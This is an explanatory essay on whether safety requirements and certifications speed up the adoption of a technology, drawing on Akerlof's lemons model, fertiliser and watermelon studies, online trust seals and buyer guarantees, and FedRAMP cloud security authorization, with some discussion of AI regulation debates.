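# When Safety Requirements Speed Up the Adoption of a Technology

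## The claim and the economics behind it

A safety requirement is a condition that a legislator, buyer or certifier imposes on a product or its seller to limit harm. Examples include crash standards for cars, hygiene inspections for restaurants and clinical trials for medicines. Many regulators believe that such requirements speed up the adoption of a technology, because people take it up sooner and in greater numbers when they have good reason to think it will not hurt them. The more common view is that requirements slow adoption, because meeting them costs money and takes time.

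The argument is now common in debates about AI. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote that civil aviation would never have grown without assurances of safety and that AI will need similar arrangements. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) also quotes Ng Cher Pong, head of the country's infocomm and media regulator, who called AI standards a "launchpad for rapid adoption". By contrast, Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, warned in December 2026 that further rules could make it harder for Britain to get the advanced American systems on which it depends, and he rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The two ministers are partly addressing different issues. Teo is concerned with demand, or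 how many people want to use AI, while Reynolds is worried about supply, or whether foreign companies will go on offering it, and a single rule could raise demand and cut supply.

Adoption is the share of possible users who use a technology, not any one seller's share of the market. The claim is that, after some period, adoption is higher under a given safety requirement than it would have been without it. This assumes that the safeguard is credible, meaning that bad products fail it much more often than good ones and buyers know this. Growth under regulation does little to prove the claim, because nobody can observe what adoption would have been without the requirement. Air travel, for example, grew alongside its safety rules, and there is no large airline industry without such rules to compare it with.

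People often confuse this claim with two others that need different evidence. The first is that safeguards are worth their cost. A rule that halves sales of a dangerous product may still be excellent, especially if the product harms people other than the buyer or seller (third-party harm). Conversely, a reassuring certificate can increase the use of a product that still harms bystanders. The second is that safeguards help innovation. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Commission's AI Office, has argued that regulation creates trust and trust stimulates innovation, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes her with approval. The same paper cites the spread of watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, under pressure from new legal duties. Watermarking tools are an innovation, but their spread is not evidence that more people use AI.

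The claim that a safeguard speeds up adoption is most easily confused with the claim that it helps the firm that has it, because sales figures seem to support both. A certified firm may win customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor. Economists call this business stealing, and it leaves total use unchanged. Only market expansion, the use that would not have happened without the safeguard, counts towards adoption.

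### Four kinds of requirement

Safety requirements differ in who imposes them and in what happens to products that don't meet them. With a voluntary badge, the seller decides whether to apply, and uncertified products stay on sale. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, describes an early American case. In 1894 fire insurers founded the bureau that later became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical fittings and devices for a fee, which gave good makers a way to stand apart from inferior ones.

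A purchasing condition is stricter, because the buyer refuses to deal with anyone who does not meet it. For example, many American insurers will not pay for treatment at a hospital without accreditation. Even if no law requires accreditation, a hospital that depends on insured patients has little choice but to get it.

General law binds every seller in a market, including those whose customers had no worries. It may require sellers to disclose information, as with nutrition labels, or it may set a minimum standard, as American law did for car rollovers in 2005. Dranove and Jin note that economists have long disagreed about whether licences and minimum standards protect quality or keep competitors out.

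Approval before sale is the strictest kind of safety requirement, and medicines are the best-known example. The product stays off the market until an authority has judged the evidence for it, so one drawback is delay. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, modeled this arrangement to ask whether it does more than make products safer. Buyers who know that a regulator has rejected some products may have more confidence in all the approved ones, including those they have never tried.

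### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

The economic case for the claim goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which takes used cars as an example of information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about quality than the buyer. After years of driving a car, its owner knows whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price suits the owners of lemons but is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on offer gets worse, buyers lower their bids, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out in turn. This is called adverse selection, because the going price attracts mainly the sellers of worse cars.

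Akerlof showed with a small example that the process can end with no trade at all. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. No other price works either, because the average quality on offer at price p is at most p/2, which a buyer values at no more than three-quarters of p. If both sides could see the quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would sell, for an average gain of 0.5 each. Hidden quality eliminates that whole gain, which is why Akerlof counted the honest business that dishonesty drives away as part of its cost.

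Akerlof also listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as remedies. Most of these need no government, so a lemons problem alone does not justify a law. He warned, though, that large private institutions of this kind can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

Something close to his model operates in the market for farm supplies in Uganda. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017) sent covert shoppers to buy 369 samples of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, from 129 shops. The average sample lacked 31% of the nitrogen it should have contained, and price did not indicate which samples were better. They estimated that less than half of the hybrid maize seed on sale was authentic. In field trials, the products as sold gave farmers a return close to zero, while authentic versions would have returned more than 80%. Yields vary so much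 for other reasons that a farmer usually could not tell the fertiliser was diluted, even after trying it for several seasons. Only about 7% of Ugandan farming households used fertiliser. Hidden quality is a large part of the explanation, since most farmers were right not to buy at the quality on sale, but high transport costs and the lack of a national subsidy also contribute.

### A rule for the buyer

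The decision that those farmers face fits into one line. Let q be the buyer's estimate of the chance that a product is good. A good product brings a benefit and a bad one causes a loss. The buyer adopts if

q × benefit − (1 − q) × loss > price.

If the benefit is 100, the loss is 200, the price is 20 and q = 0.7, the product is worth 70 − 60 = 10 to the buyer. That is less than the price, so she doesn't buy it. She would buy it if q were only slightly higher, above about 0.73.

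Suppose a certifier runs a strict test that passes 95% of good products and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 products, 665 of the 700 good ones pass, along with 30 of the 300 bad ones. A certified product is therefore good with probability 665/695, or about 0.96, and is worth about 87 to the buyer. Even if testing raises the price from 20 to 35, the product is worth far more than it costs. A lax test that passes 90% of the bad products lets through 270 of them with the 665 good ones. This raises the probability that a product is good only from 0.70 to 0.71. The product is then worth 13, still less than the old price of 20.

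| Buyer and test | q | Value to buyer | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful buyer, no test | 0.70 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Doubtful buyer, strict test | 0.96 | 87 | 35 | 52 |
| Doubtful buyer, lax test | 0.71 | 13 | 20 | −7 |
| Confident buyer, no test | 0.95 | 85 | 20 | 65 |
| Confident buyer, strict test | 0.99 | 98 | 35 | 63 |

A safeguard can also reduce the buyer's loss. Suppose sellers promise to cover half of it. The product is then worth 70 − 30 = 40 to the doubtful buyer, who buys it at 20. But sellers pay out an average of 30 per sale, and if they all add that to the price, the buyer faces a price of 50 for something worth 40 and is no better off than before. The guarantee raises adoption when it separates sellers of good products from sellers of bad ones. Sellers of good products never have to pay and can keep the price at 20, while sellers of bad products pay 100 on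 every sale and have a strong incentive to leave the market.

The rule doesn't apply to some buyers because an insurer, a procurement office or a statute forbids the purchase unless a condition is met. Until then, these buyers won't adopt the product, however good it is and however sure they are of it. A certificate that satisfies the condition opens the market to them, even if it changes no one's opinion of the product.

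### When the rule favours a safeguard

The confident buyer in the table already uses the product. The strict test removes a doubt worth about 13 to her but adds 15 to the price, so she loses slightly. With these numbers, a buyer breaks even at a q of about 0.94 and loses from the test at any higher q. A safeguard does little to speed up adoption unless doubt about quality is what keeps people away.

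That doubt can be justified or mistaken, and the remedy depends on which it is. Ugandan farmers needed better fertiliser, since an honest report on what the shops sold would only have confirmed their caution. In *Misperceived quality*, Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues found that farmers in neighbouring Tanzania were wrong to think the fertiliser on sale was poor. Many bags looked degraded, farmers took this as a sign of low nutrient content, and sellers had little incentive to correct them. Credible assurance that the fertiliser was already good might have been enough there.

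Other barriers remain even when people have perfect information. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the same buying rule on 330 people. Participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, earned money for each right answer, and could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%; the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. In one condition, nine of the ten systems were bad, but full information let participants identify the good one with certainty. They handed over 57.7% of decisions, compared with about a third for people who faced the same mix with partial or no information. They still made more than 40% of decisions themselves, although the good system was more accurate. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish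 to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons. A better certificate would not obviously fix any of these.

The lax test shows why a safeguard must separate good products from bad. Bai (2025), in *Melons as Lemons*, in effect tested this among 60 watermelon sellers in Shijiazhuang, China. Sellers could judge a melon's sweetness better than their customers could, yet every stall sold one mixed pile at one price. Bai gave some sellers a cheap sticker to mark their better melons and others an expensive laser-cut label. Sellers with the laser label offered sweeter fruit, charged more, sold more, and earned 30 to 40% more in sales profits. The sticker group did no better than sellers without labels. Neither label involved an inspection. The laser label worked because it was too expensive to be worth putting on poor melons, and shoppers understood this. When Bai withdrew it, the markets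 went back to selling melons in a single pile the following season.

The strict test could add up to 67 to the price before it drove the doubtful buyer away, but a smaller increase would drive away some other customers. Suppose a confident buyer, with q at 0.95, would get a benefit of only 35 from the product. She values it at about 23 and buys it at 20. The strict test raises her valuation to about 34 but the price to 35, so she stops using it. A law that applies to everyone therefore brings in doubters and pushes out confident people who have only a modest use for the product. Its effect on adoption depends on how many people are in each group.

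Sellers make similar calculations. In a model of one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build on it, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, while a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or make the provider leave the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophic risks. Earlier game-theory models, which *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) reviews briefly, similarly suggest that regulation can encourage people to adopt safe AI, but that too much of it can keep valuable AI from being adopted at all. Like the worked example, these models show what can happen under their assumptions, but not whether an actual rule would help or hinder adoption.

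### New use, moved sales and survey answers

Evidence on adoption has to separate market expansion from business stealing (sales taken from competitors), and a seller's own sales figures are rarely enough to do that. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site. The badge raised demand for a seller most in categories where few others had one. This suggests a good deal of business stealing, because a badge that helps buyers choose between sellers stops being useful once every seller has it. Bai's results leave the same question open, since the extra sales of laser-labeled melons may have come partly from competing stalls.

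Erlei and colleagues could observe both effects because they recorded every decision. In some conditions participants saw only an accuracy label, which all the good systems and a third of the bad ones carried. Where six of the ten systems were bad, the label raised the chance that a high-rated system was good from 0.4 to about 0.67, enough to make the expected payoff from using AI positive instead of negative. The buying rule therefore predicted a jump in use, but total use did not change. Participants did move from bad systems to good ones, and they earned more as a result. They had not been told how many systems were bad, and their guesses were poor, which may partly explain why use did not rise.

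A second difficulty is that much of the evidence for the claim is stated preference, what people say they would do, rather than revealed preference, what they do when the choice is real. The Tanzanian research has both. The University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it* reports that, in interviews with 165 farmers, learning that fertiliser had passed a laboratory test raised the amount they were willing to pay by about 50%. A randomised trial then tested the idea in 100 markets and 148 villages, according to J-PAL's *Building Trust in Fertilizer Quality Among Farmers in Tanzania*. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) found that telling farmers and sellers about the good test results improved farmers' opinion of the product and raised both purchases and use. This is adoption in the strict sense, and it came from information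 alone, about fertiliser that was already sound.

Stated and revealed preferences do not always agree so well. Bai asked households to imagine an ordinary pile of watermelons next to a premium one, and on average they said they would pay 28% more for the premium fruit, but no seller in the actual markets earned such a premium. The households may not have been exaggerating, because the survey let them take the better quality as given, while nobody at the stall could prove it. Likewise, people who tell a pollster they would use AI more if it were certified are assuming that the certificate works.

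## Trust seals and buyer guarantees in online shopping

Online shops provide a better test of safety badges than surveys do, because a retailer can show a badge to a random subset of visitors and compare how many people buy with and without it. Such experiments suggest that badges raise sales. Researchers can also check whether the sites that display a badge are safer than the rest, and this work suggests that the best-known badge of the 2000s went disproportionately to unsafe sites.

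### How a seal works

A trust seal is a small logo that an outside organisation allows a website to display, usually on a registration form or checkout page, as a sign that the site meets certain standards. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2010), in *The effects of Web assurance seals on consumers' initial trust*, sort seals by the worry they address. Privacy seals, such as TRUSTe's, cover what a site does with personal information. Security seals, such as VeriSign's, cover encryption. Transaction seals cover whether the seller deals fairly and fulfils orders. The Better Business Bureau, an American self-regulatory body, offered one through its BBBOnLine programme. Shoppers can click on a seal to check that it is genuine.

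Sites apply and pay for trust seals. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its privacy seal and BBBOnLine up to $7,000 for a similar one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' accounts of their own practices. Applicants had to disclose what information they collected and how they used it, and to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process. BBBOnLine had about three dozen privacy rules, and also required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and membership of a local bureau, which had its own conditions. Neither programme restricted what software a site offered for download or how much email it sent. Some of TRUSTe's rules only repeated existing duties, such as the legal requirement to let people unsubscribe from marketing email.

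Shoppers seem not to know these details. Edelman argues that they take a seal as a general sign of an honest business, which is much more than a privacy seal certifies.

### Whether seals raise sales

Laboratory studies have had mixed results on whether seals make people trust a site. Of ten earlier studies that Hu and colleagues list, four found a positive effect and six found none. In one of the six, people disclosed more personal information when a site had a privacy statement, but adding TRUSTe's seal made no difference. In their own experiment, Hu and colleagues varied whether a seal promised privacy, security or fair transactions. A privacy promise raised trust less when the seal also promised security or fair transactions, so a seal that covered all three was not necessarily better than a narrower one.

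In *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing*, Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions from a field experiment in which an online retailer randomly showed a trust seal to some visitors. Visitors who saw the seal were more likely to buy. In *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, Özpolat and Jank (2015) examined more than a quarter of a million transactions from similar experiments at 493 retailers. Seals increased the chance of a completed purchase more for small retailers than large ones, and more for new shoppers than experienced ones. They also had a larger effect on expensive shopping carts, but only in the later stages of a purchase. Displaying more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase, perhaps because so many seals remind them of what might go wrong.

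This pattern fits the buying rule, since returning customers of a large retailer need little reassurance from a badge. The eBay badge that Elfenbein and colleagues studied was also most helpful to sellers with shorter track records.

A large seal provider ran the experiments in both studies and gave the researchers the data. Random assignment makes it hard for a provider to bias the result of any single experiment, but the provider still had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the retailers that agree to take part may be the ones that expect a seal to help them. The experiments also measured only whether people bought, so they could not show whether shoppers were later glad they had.

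### Who buys a seal

Unfamiliar sellers gain most from a seal, and some of them are untrustworthy. Edelman compared the lists of sites that TRUSTe and BBBOnLine had certified with safety ratings for about half a million of the most popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a different email address into each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

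| Sites among the most popular half-million | Number rated | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By Edelman's counts, TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, which makes it worse than the lax test in the previous section. A site with the seal had a 94.6% chance of being safe, compared with 97.5% for a site without one, so a shopper who knew these figures should have trusted a site a little less on seeing the seal.

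Part of the gap could exist simply because TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, and a site with downloads and sign-up forms can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than a plain one. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with such features. The gap became smaller but remained statistically significant. It also persisted when he controlled for popularity and the type of web address.

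The evidence in BBBOnLine's favour is weaker than it looks in the table. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and the difference between that and the three found could easily be chance. Among complex sites alone, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, but this was not statistically significant either. The data are too limited to show that its stricter checks picked out safer sites, although Edelman and his industry sources think they did.

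Stricter checks were bad for the business of companies that issued trust seals. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, was slow to approve applicants and had a backlog of them. It later closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006.

### A certifier that earns a fee for every yes

TRUSTe's income came from yearly fees paid by the sites it certified, so higher standards would have cost it money, at least in the short run. The record Edelman collected fits this incentive. TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

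TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings on its company blog. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe responded to the four sites that Edelman had named as bad by saying that two had left the programme, one was on its list because of a database error, and one would have to submit its software to a new inspection scheme.

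TRUSTe's point about changes has some merit. A site may be better than it was before it applied and still be worse than the average site, so comparing certified with uncertified sites cannot show whether certification improves sites' behaviour. But a shopper looking at a seal wants to know whether the site is safe now. The 12% failure rate does not answer that question either, because it is not a measure of how many of the 88% who passed were bad.

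The answers about individual sites were less convincing. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that one of the two departed members had been certified for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight. The site listed in error had been on the public list for at least 17 months, along with several nearly identical sites from the same owner.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company that published its own ratings of websites, but there is also evidence that doesn't depend on those ratings. New York's attorney general sued Direct Revenue, one of the four named companies, for distributing advertising software that installed itself without consent. The same office sued Gratis Internet, which had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy. TRUSTe had investigated Gratis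 in 2004 and cleared it, though it later expelled the company and noted that it had done so before the lawsuit.

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. In November 2014 it alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year and had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled, and the final order (FTC, 2015) required it to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. The case did not accuse the certified sites of misconduct, but it supports Edelman's central criticism that the seal depended on too little inspection.

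### When the certifier inspects the goods

Unknown sellers of collectible cards also buy certificates, but in that market the certificates seem to work. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analysed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Sellers paid an independent company to grade the card in 4% of listings, described its condition themselves at no cost in 33%, and made no claim about its quality in 63%. Paid grading was most common for expensive cards and for sellers with weaker reputations, while well-regarded sellers of cheaper cards tended to describe the condition themselves.

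Their model explains why a good reputation is enough for some cards but not others. Suppose that 30% of cards are in top condition, and that buyers value those cards at $60 and all others at nothing. A seller with a poor card who makes no claim gets the average value, $18. If she falsely claims top condition and buyers believe her, she gets $60 but loses future sales because of angry feedback. A seller with a perfect record would lose $50 that way, leaving her only $10, so she stays honest. A seller with half that reputation would lose $25 and keep $35, so she lies. Buyers therefore have reason to believe the first seller's description but not the second's. If grading cost $20, the second seller would want to pay for certification once her good cards were worth more than about $64, and the first only once hers were worth at least $100.

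The model assumes that a poor card can never pass inspection, but an untrustworthy company could get TRUSTe's seal. In both markets, less reputable sellers are more likely to seek certification. This does little harm when a grader examines each card and fails the bad ones, but a great deal when the certifier mostly takes the applicant's word, as TRUSTe did. A grader also judges one card at one moment, whereas TRUSTe vouched for a whole company's continuing conduct, which is much harder to check.

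### How a seal can raise sales and still mislead

Under the buying rule, a seal raises sales if it raises the shopper's estimate of the chance that a site is good. It protects her only if that chance really is higher among sites with the seal. A seal can therefore raise sales without protecting shoppers, and the field experiments measured only sales. A retailer can find out whether a seal pays for itself by showing it to a random set of visitors, as the seal provider did, without knowing whether the certifier's other clients are honest. When the FTC announced the TRUSTe case, it remarked, "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (quoted in Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*).

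Shoppers may respond mainly to how a seal looks. TrustSignals' *Do Trust Badges Work?*, a marketing article, describes a 2023 test by Baymard, which researches the design of online shops. A made-up padlock with the words "Secure Checkout" and no certifier behind it beat several genuine but little-known security seals. Norton's seal was nearly 20 times as likely as Thawte's or GeoTrust's to give people the best sense of trust, although the same company owns all three brands and runs the same certification for each. The test measured impressions rather than purchases, and the article comes from a business with an interest in the subject. If the finding is right, a strict but little-known certifier will have trouble competing with a lax but well-known one.

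Shoppers should eventually learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites would then stop buying it, but Edelman gives two reasons why this may not happen for years. Some shoppers may never learn, and others may learn slowly because they judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and Microsoft and eBay both displayed its seal. Less reputable sites that joined later could benefit from the trust these companies had created. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 1.8% of the list in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to apply recent ratings to old membership lists, so the trend holds only if the sites that were untrustworthy later had been untrustworthy all along.

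A misleading seal can speed up adoption for a while. Researchers who find more purchases in an experiment cannot tell from that result whether a safeguard is credible or only looks credible, and the harm from a misleading one appears only after the sale.

### Guarantees that pay out

A guarantee seems harder to fake than a seal, because someone has to pay when things go wrong. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine offered no such guarantee. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings.

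Some companies combine a trust seal with a buyer guarantee. One of them, buySAFE, guaranteed delivery of purchases up to $500, offered up to $10,000 of protection against identity theft and refunded up to $100 if the retailer later cut its price. Shoppers could read these terms by clicking on its seal. The retailer OrientalFurniture.com tested the seal and the offer for several weeks and found that visitors who saw them were 7.6% more likely to buy, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360. The test could not separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the seal.

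Marketplaces can extend such protection to every sale. In *Reputation and Regulations*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when eBay, which already gave badges to reputable sellers, began compensating buyers whom sellers had cheated. Badged sellers could no longer charge as much extra, as one would expect if buyers needed the badge less. Sellers improved their quality, and poor sellers left the site at a higher rate. Hui and colleagues estimate that the protection raised total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%. Such a gain can come from better goods and fewer disappointments, so it doesn't imply that more people shopped.

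### A guarantee that may have backfired

Guarantees for buyers can also attract dishonest sellers. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, studied Eachnet, an auction site modelled on eBay that handled nearly 90% of China's online trade between consumers. Few people had credit cards, and buyers typically paid sellers in other cities before the sellers sent the goods. In October 2001 Eachnet began to compensate cheated buyers for up to 3,000 yuan a purchase, enough to cover 98% of sales in full. In September 2002 it reduced the limit to 1,000 yuan and stopped paying the first 100 yuan of any loss, probably because claims had become too expensive.

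One model of buyer guarantees has honest sellers, who always deliver what they promise, and opportunists, who cheat when it is profitable. A guarantee makes buyers willing to pay more, so prices go up. Higher prices attract both types, but they attract opportunists more strongly because their profit margins are thinner. Suppose an honest seller makes 50 on a sale and an opportunist expects to make 30, after allowing for the risk of punishment. If the price rises by 10, the honest seller's profit grows by a fifth and the opportunist's by a third. The proportion of cheats increases, and sensible buyers come to expect this. Under some conditions the market ends up smaller than it would have been with no guarantee.

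Cai and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million listings from June 2001 to March 2003. They compared goods at different prices, since the 2002 change removed all cover from cheap goods but only part of it from more expensive ones. Going from no cover to full cover reduced the chance that a seller received positive feedback by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 54%, and the drop was larger for goods priced above 500 yuan. Full cover was also associated with final prices about 75% higher. In product categories with full cover, the numbers of listings and sellers were each about half of what their trends would otherwise have implied. Eachnet was growing quickly throughout, so protection is associated with slower growth, not a decline.

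The result on feedback is more persuasive than the result on growth. Most of the drop in positive feedback remained when the researchers compared the same seller under different levels of cover. This suggests that the drop came more from existing sellers becoming less careful than from dishonest sellers joining. The growth estimate is reliable only if cheap and expensive goods would have followed steady trends without the policy change. Trade in low-value goods was booming, and extra growth after September 2002 that had nothing to do with the policy would look like a benefit of withdrawing protection. The proposed mechanism also seems too weak. Buyers who expect to be cheated should complete fewer purchases, which would discourage sellers from listing. But full cover reduced the share of listings that ended in a sale by only about 0.4 percentage points in the main estimate, too little to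 explain the loss of half the listings.

Cai and colleagues blame the design of the scheme. Eachnet reimbursed buyers out of its own funds, so a cheat kept the money. From February 2002, sellers received a warning for each proven complaint and were expelled after three warnings, but they were not fined. Cai and colleagues contrast this with American lemon laws, which make the seller of a defective car refund the buyer, so the cheat loses as much as the buyer gets back. As in the earlier worked example, guarantees drive out bad sellers when those sellers bear the cost. This seems to have happened on eBay, where poor sellers left after the guarantee arrived, but apparently not on Eachnet.

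### More online shopping, or the same shopping elsewhere

Very little of this evidence shows that seals or guarantees increased online shopping as a whole. The seal experiments recorded one shop's sessions, and a shopper who left a site without a seal may have bought the same thing from a competitor or come back the next day. The strong effect on new shoppers does not prove that online shopping grew, because Özpolat's dissertation, *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, describes them as first-time visitors to a website, and many had presumably bought from other sites before.

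Online shopping had room to grow. Hu and colleagues report that it made up only 3.3% of American retail sales in 2008, and Edelman argues that people would buy more online if they had less reason to fear fraud. But online sales kept growing even while, by Edelman's own figures, the best-known privacy seal was a slight sign that a site was untrustworthy.

Badges on eBay again seem to have moved sales between sellers, since the extra price buyers paid to sellers with badges fell once buyers had protection. The welfare estimate does not show how much of the gain from buyer protection came from new purchases.

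Eachnet is the only case here in which researchers measured market size, and their estimate goes against the claim that safeguards speed up adoption. But the estimate covers listings and sellers, not the share of Chinese consumers who shopped online. A direct test would give a seal or guarantee to every seller in some cities and to no sellers in others, then count how many people in each city bought anything online.

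## Security certification and the move to cloud computing

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage or finished software over the internet instead of running them in-house. Customers hand their data to a company whose security they cannot easily inspect, so the seller again knows more than the buyer. Online shoppers can ignore a trust seal, but federal policy forbids American government agencies to use most cloud services without a security authorization. A certificate may reassure some doubtful customers, but in the government market it mostly permits sales that the policy would otherwise block.

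### How a certificate becomes a condition of purchase

A bank that wants to rent payroll software must check whether the provider encrypts data, limits what its staff can see and repairs known flaws quickly. Without a shared standard, the bank sends the provider a long questionnaire and studies the answers, and every other customer does the same. An independent auditor's report is cheaper for both sides, so the bank starts to ask for one and eventually stops considering providers that have none. Like hospital accreditation, the report becomes compulsory in practice, although no law requires it.

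Federal law makes each American government agency responsible for the security of its information, including information that contractors hold, according to *Cloud Computing Security*, a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each agency used to vet cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the agencies, created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to replace these checks with a shared one. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme under the slogan "do once, use many times". Agencies had until June 2014 to comply.

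### From application to reuse

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the process as it worked before recent reforms. A provider first classified its service as low, moderate or high level, based on how much damage a breach could do. It then had to apply to a joint board of officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, or find a single agency willing to sponsor it.

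The provider then wrote a security plan and hired a FedRAMP-accredited assessment firm, which tested the service's security controls and reported the results. The provider listed the weaknesses that remained, with dates for fixing them. The sponsoring agency reviewed these documents and questioned the provider. If the agency accepted the remaining risk, it signed an "authority to operate". FedRAMP's office then made a final check and listed the service as authorized on its public website, the Marketplace.

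A second agency that wanted the service could read the existing documents instead of commissioning new tests. It still had to decide for itself whether to accept the risk and, if it did, sign its own authority to operate and send FedRAMP a copy. It also had to secure its own part of the system, which the provider's authorization did not cover. A 2019 GAO review covered ten such systems in four agencies. Nine of the ten security plans did not fully describe the controls the agency was responsible for, and only three test reports summarised the results for every control GAO had selected.

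Private companies rely on two similar documents. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits how a company identifies its risks, chooses safeguards and checks them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly audits in between. Neither scheme has an equivalent of FedRAMP's office, which reads the assessor's findings before the government relies on them.

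### What one assessment saves and costs

Suppose a full review of a service costs the buyer $200,000 and the seller $300,000, and reading an existing review costs a buyer $20,000. If five buyers each ran a separate review, the total would be $2.5 million, while one review and four readings would cost $580,000. With only one buyer, sharing reviews saves nothing, and it costs more if the common standard is stricter than the one that buyer would have chosen.

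Actual authorization costs vary so much that nobody can give a typical figure. For a 2024 review, GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers for their costs from 2020 to 2022. Most agency estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000, but a few were as low as $12,000 and one reached $706,000. Eight providers reported costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million, totaling about $12.4 million, but they did not all count the same expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessment firm, while a small company's $3 million also included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes.

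Such costs matter most to providers with few government customers. The eight providers spent about $1.5 million each on average. A provider that earned a profit of $100,000 a year from each agency would need to serve five agencies for three years to recover that sum. Some providers had to rebuild parts of services designed for commercial customers, for example by changing the encryption. An official at one agency told GAO in 2019 that providers did not want to go through the process unless there was enough federal demand.

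There is less evidence on how long authorization takes. In December 2025, FedRAMP (2025) told its board that it was processing agencies' packages faster than its 30-day target. That target covers only FedRAMP's final review, after the provider has found a sponsor, adapted its service and been assessed. Agencies and providers complained to GAO about delays throughout the process, and one provider waited several months for the joint board to answer its requests for an update.

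### What the counts measure

The number of FedRAMP authorizations has grown quickly. GAO counted each agency's authorizations separately at the 24 largest agencies, so a service that five agencies authorized counts five times. FedRAMP's own figures count each service once.

| Date | Authorizations at the 24 largest agencies | Services with FedRAMP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 390 | – |
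| July 2019 | 926 | – |
| April 2023 | 1,478 | 300 |
| April 2025 | – | more than 400 |
| July 2026 | – | about 660 |

The 2025 count comes from FedRAMP (2025). The last figure is the number of services that FedRAMP emailed in July 2026 to check that their security contacts would respond. Of these, 652 replied, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking the certification of the ten that did not.

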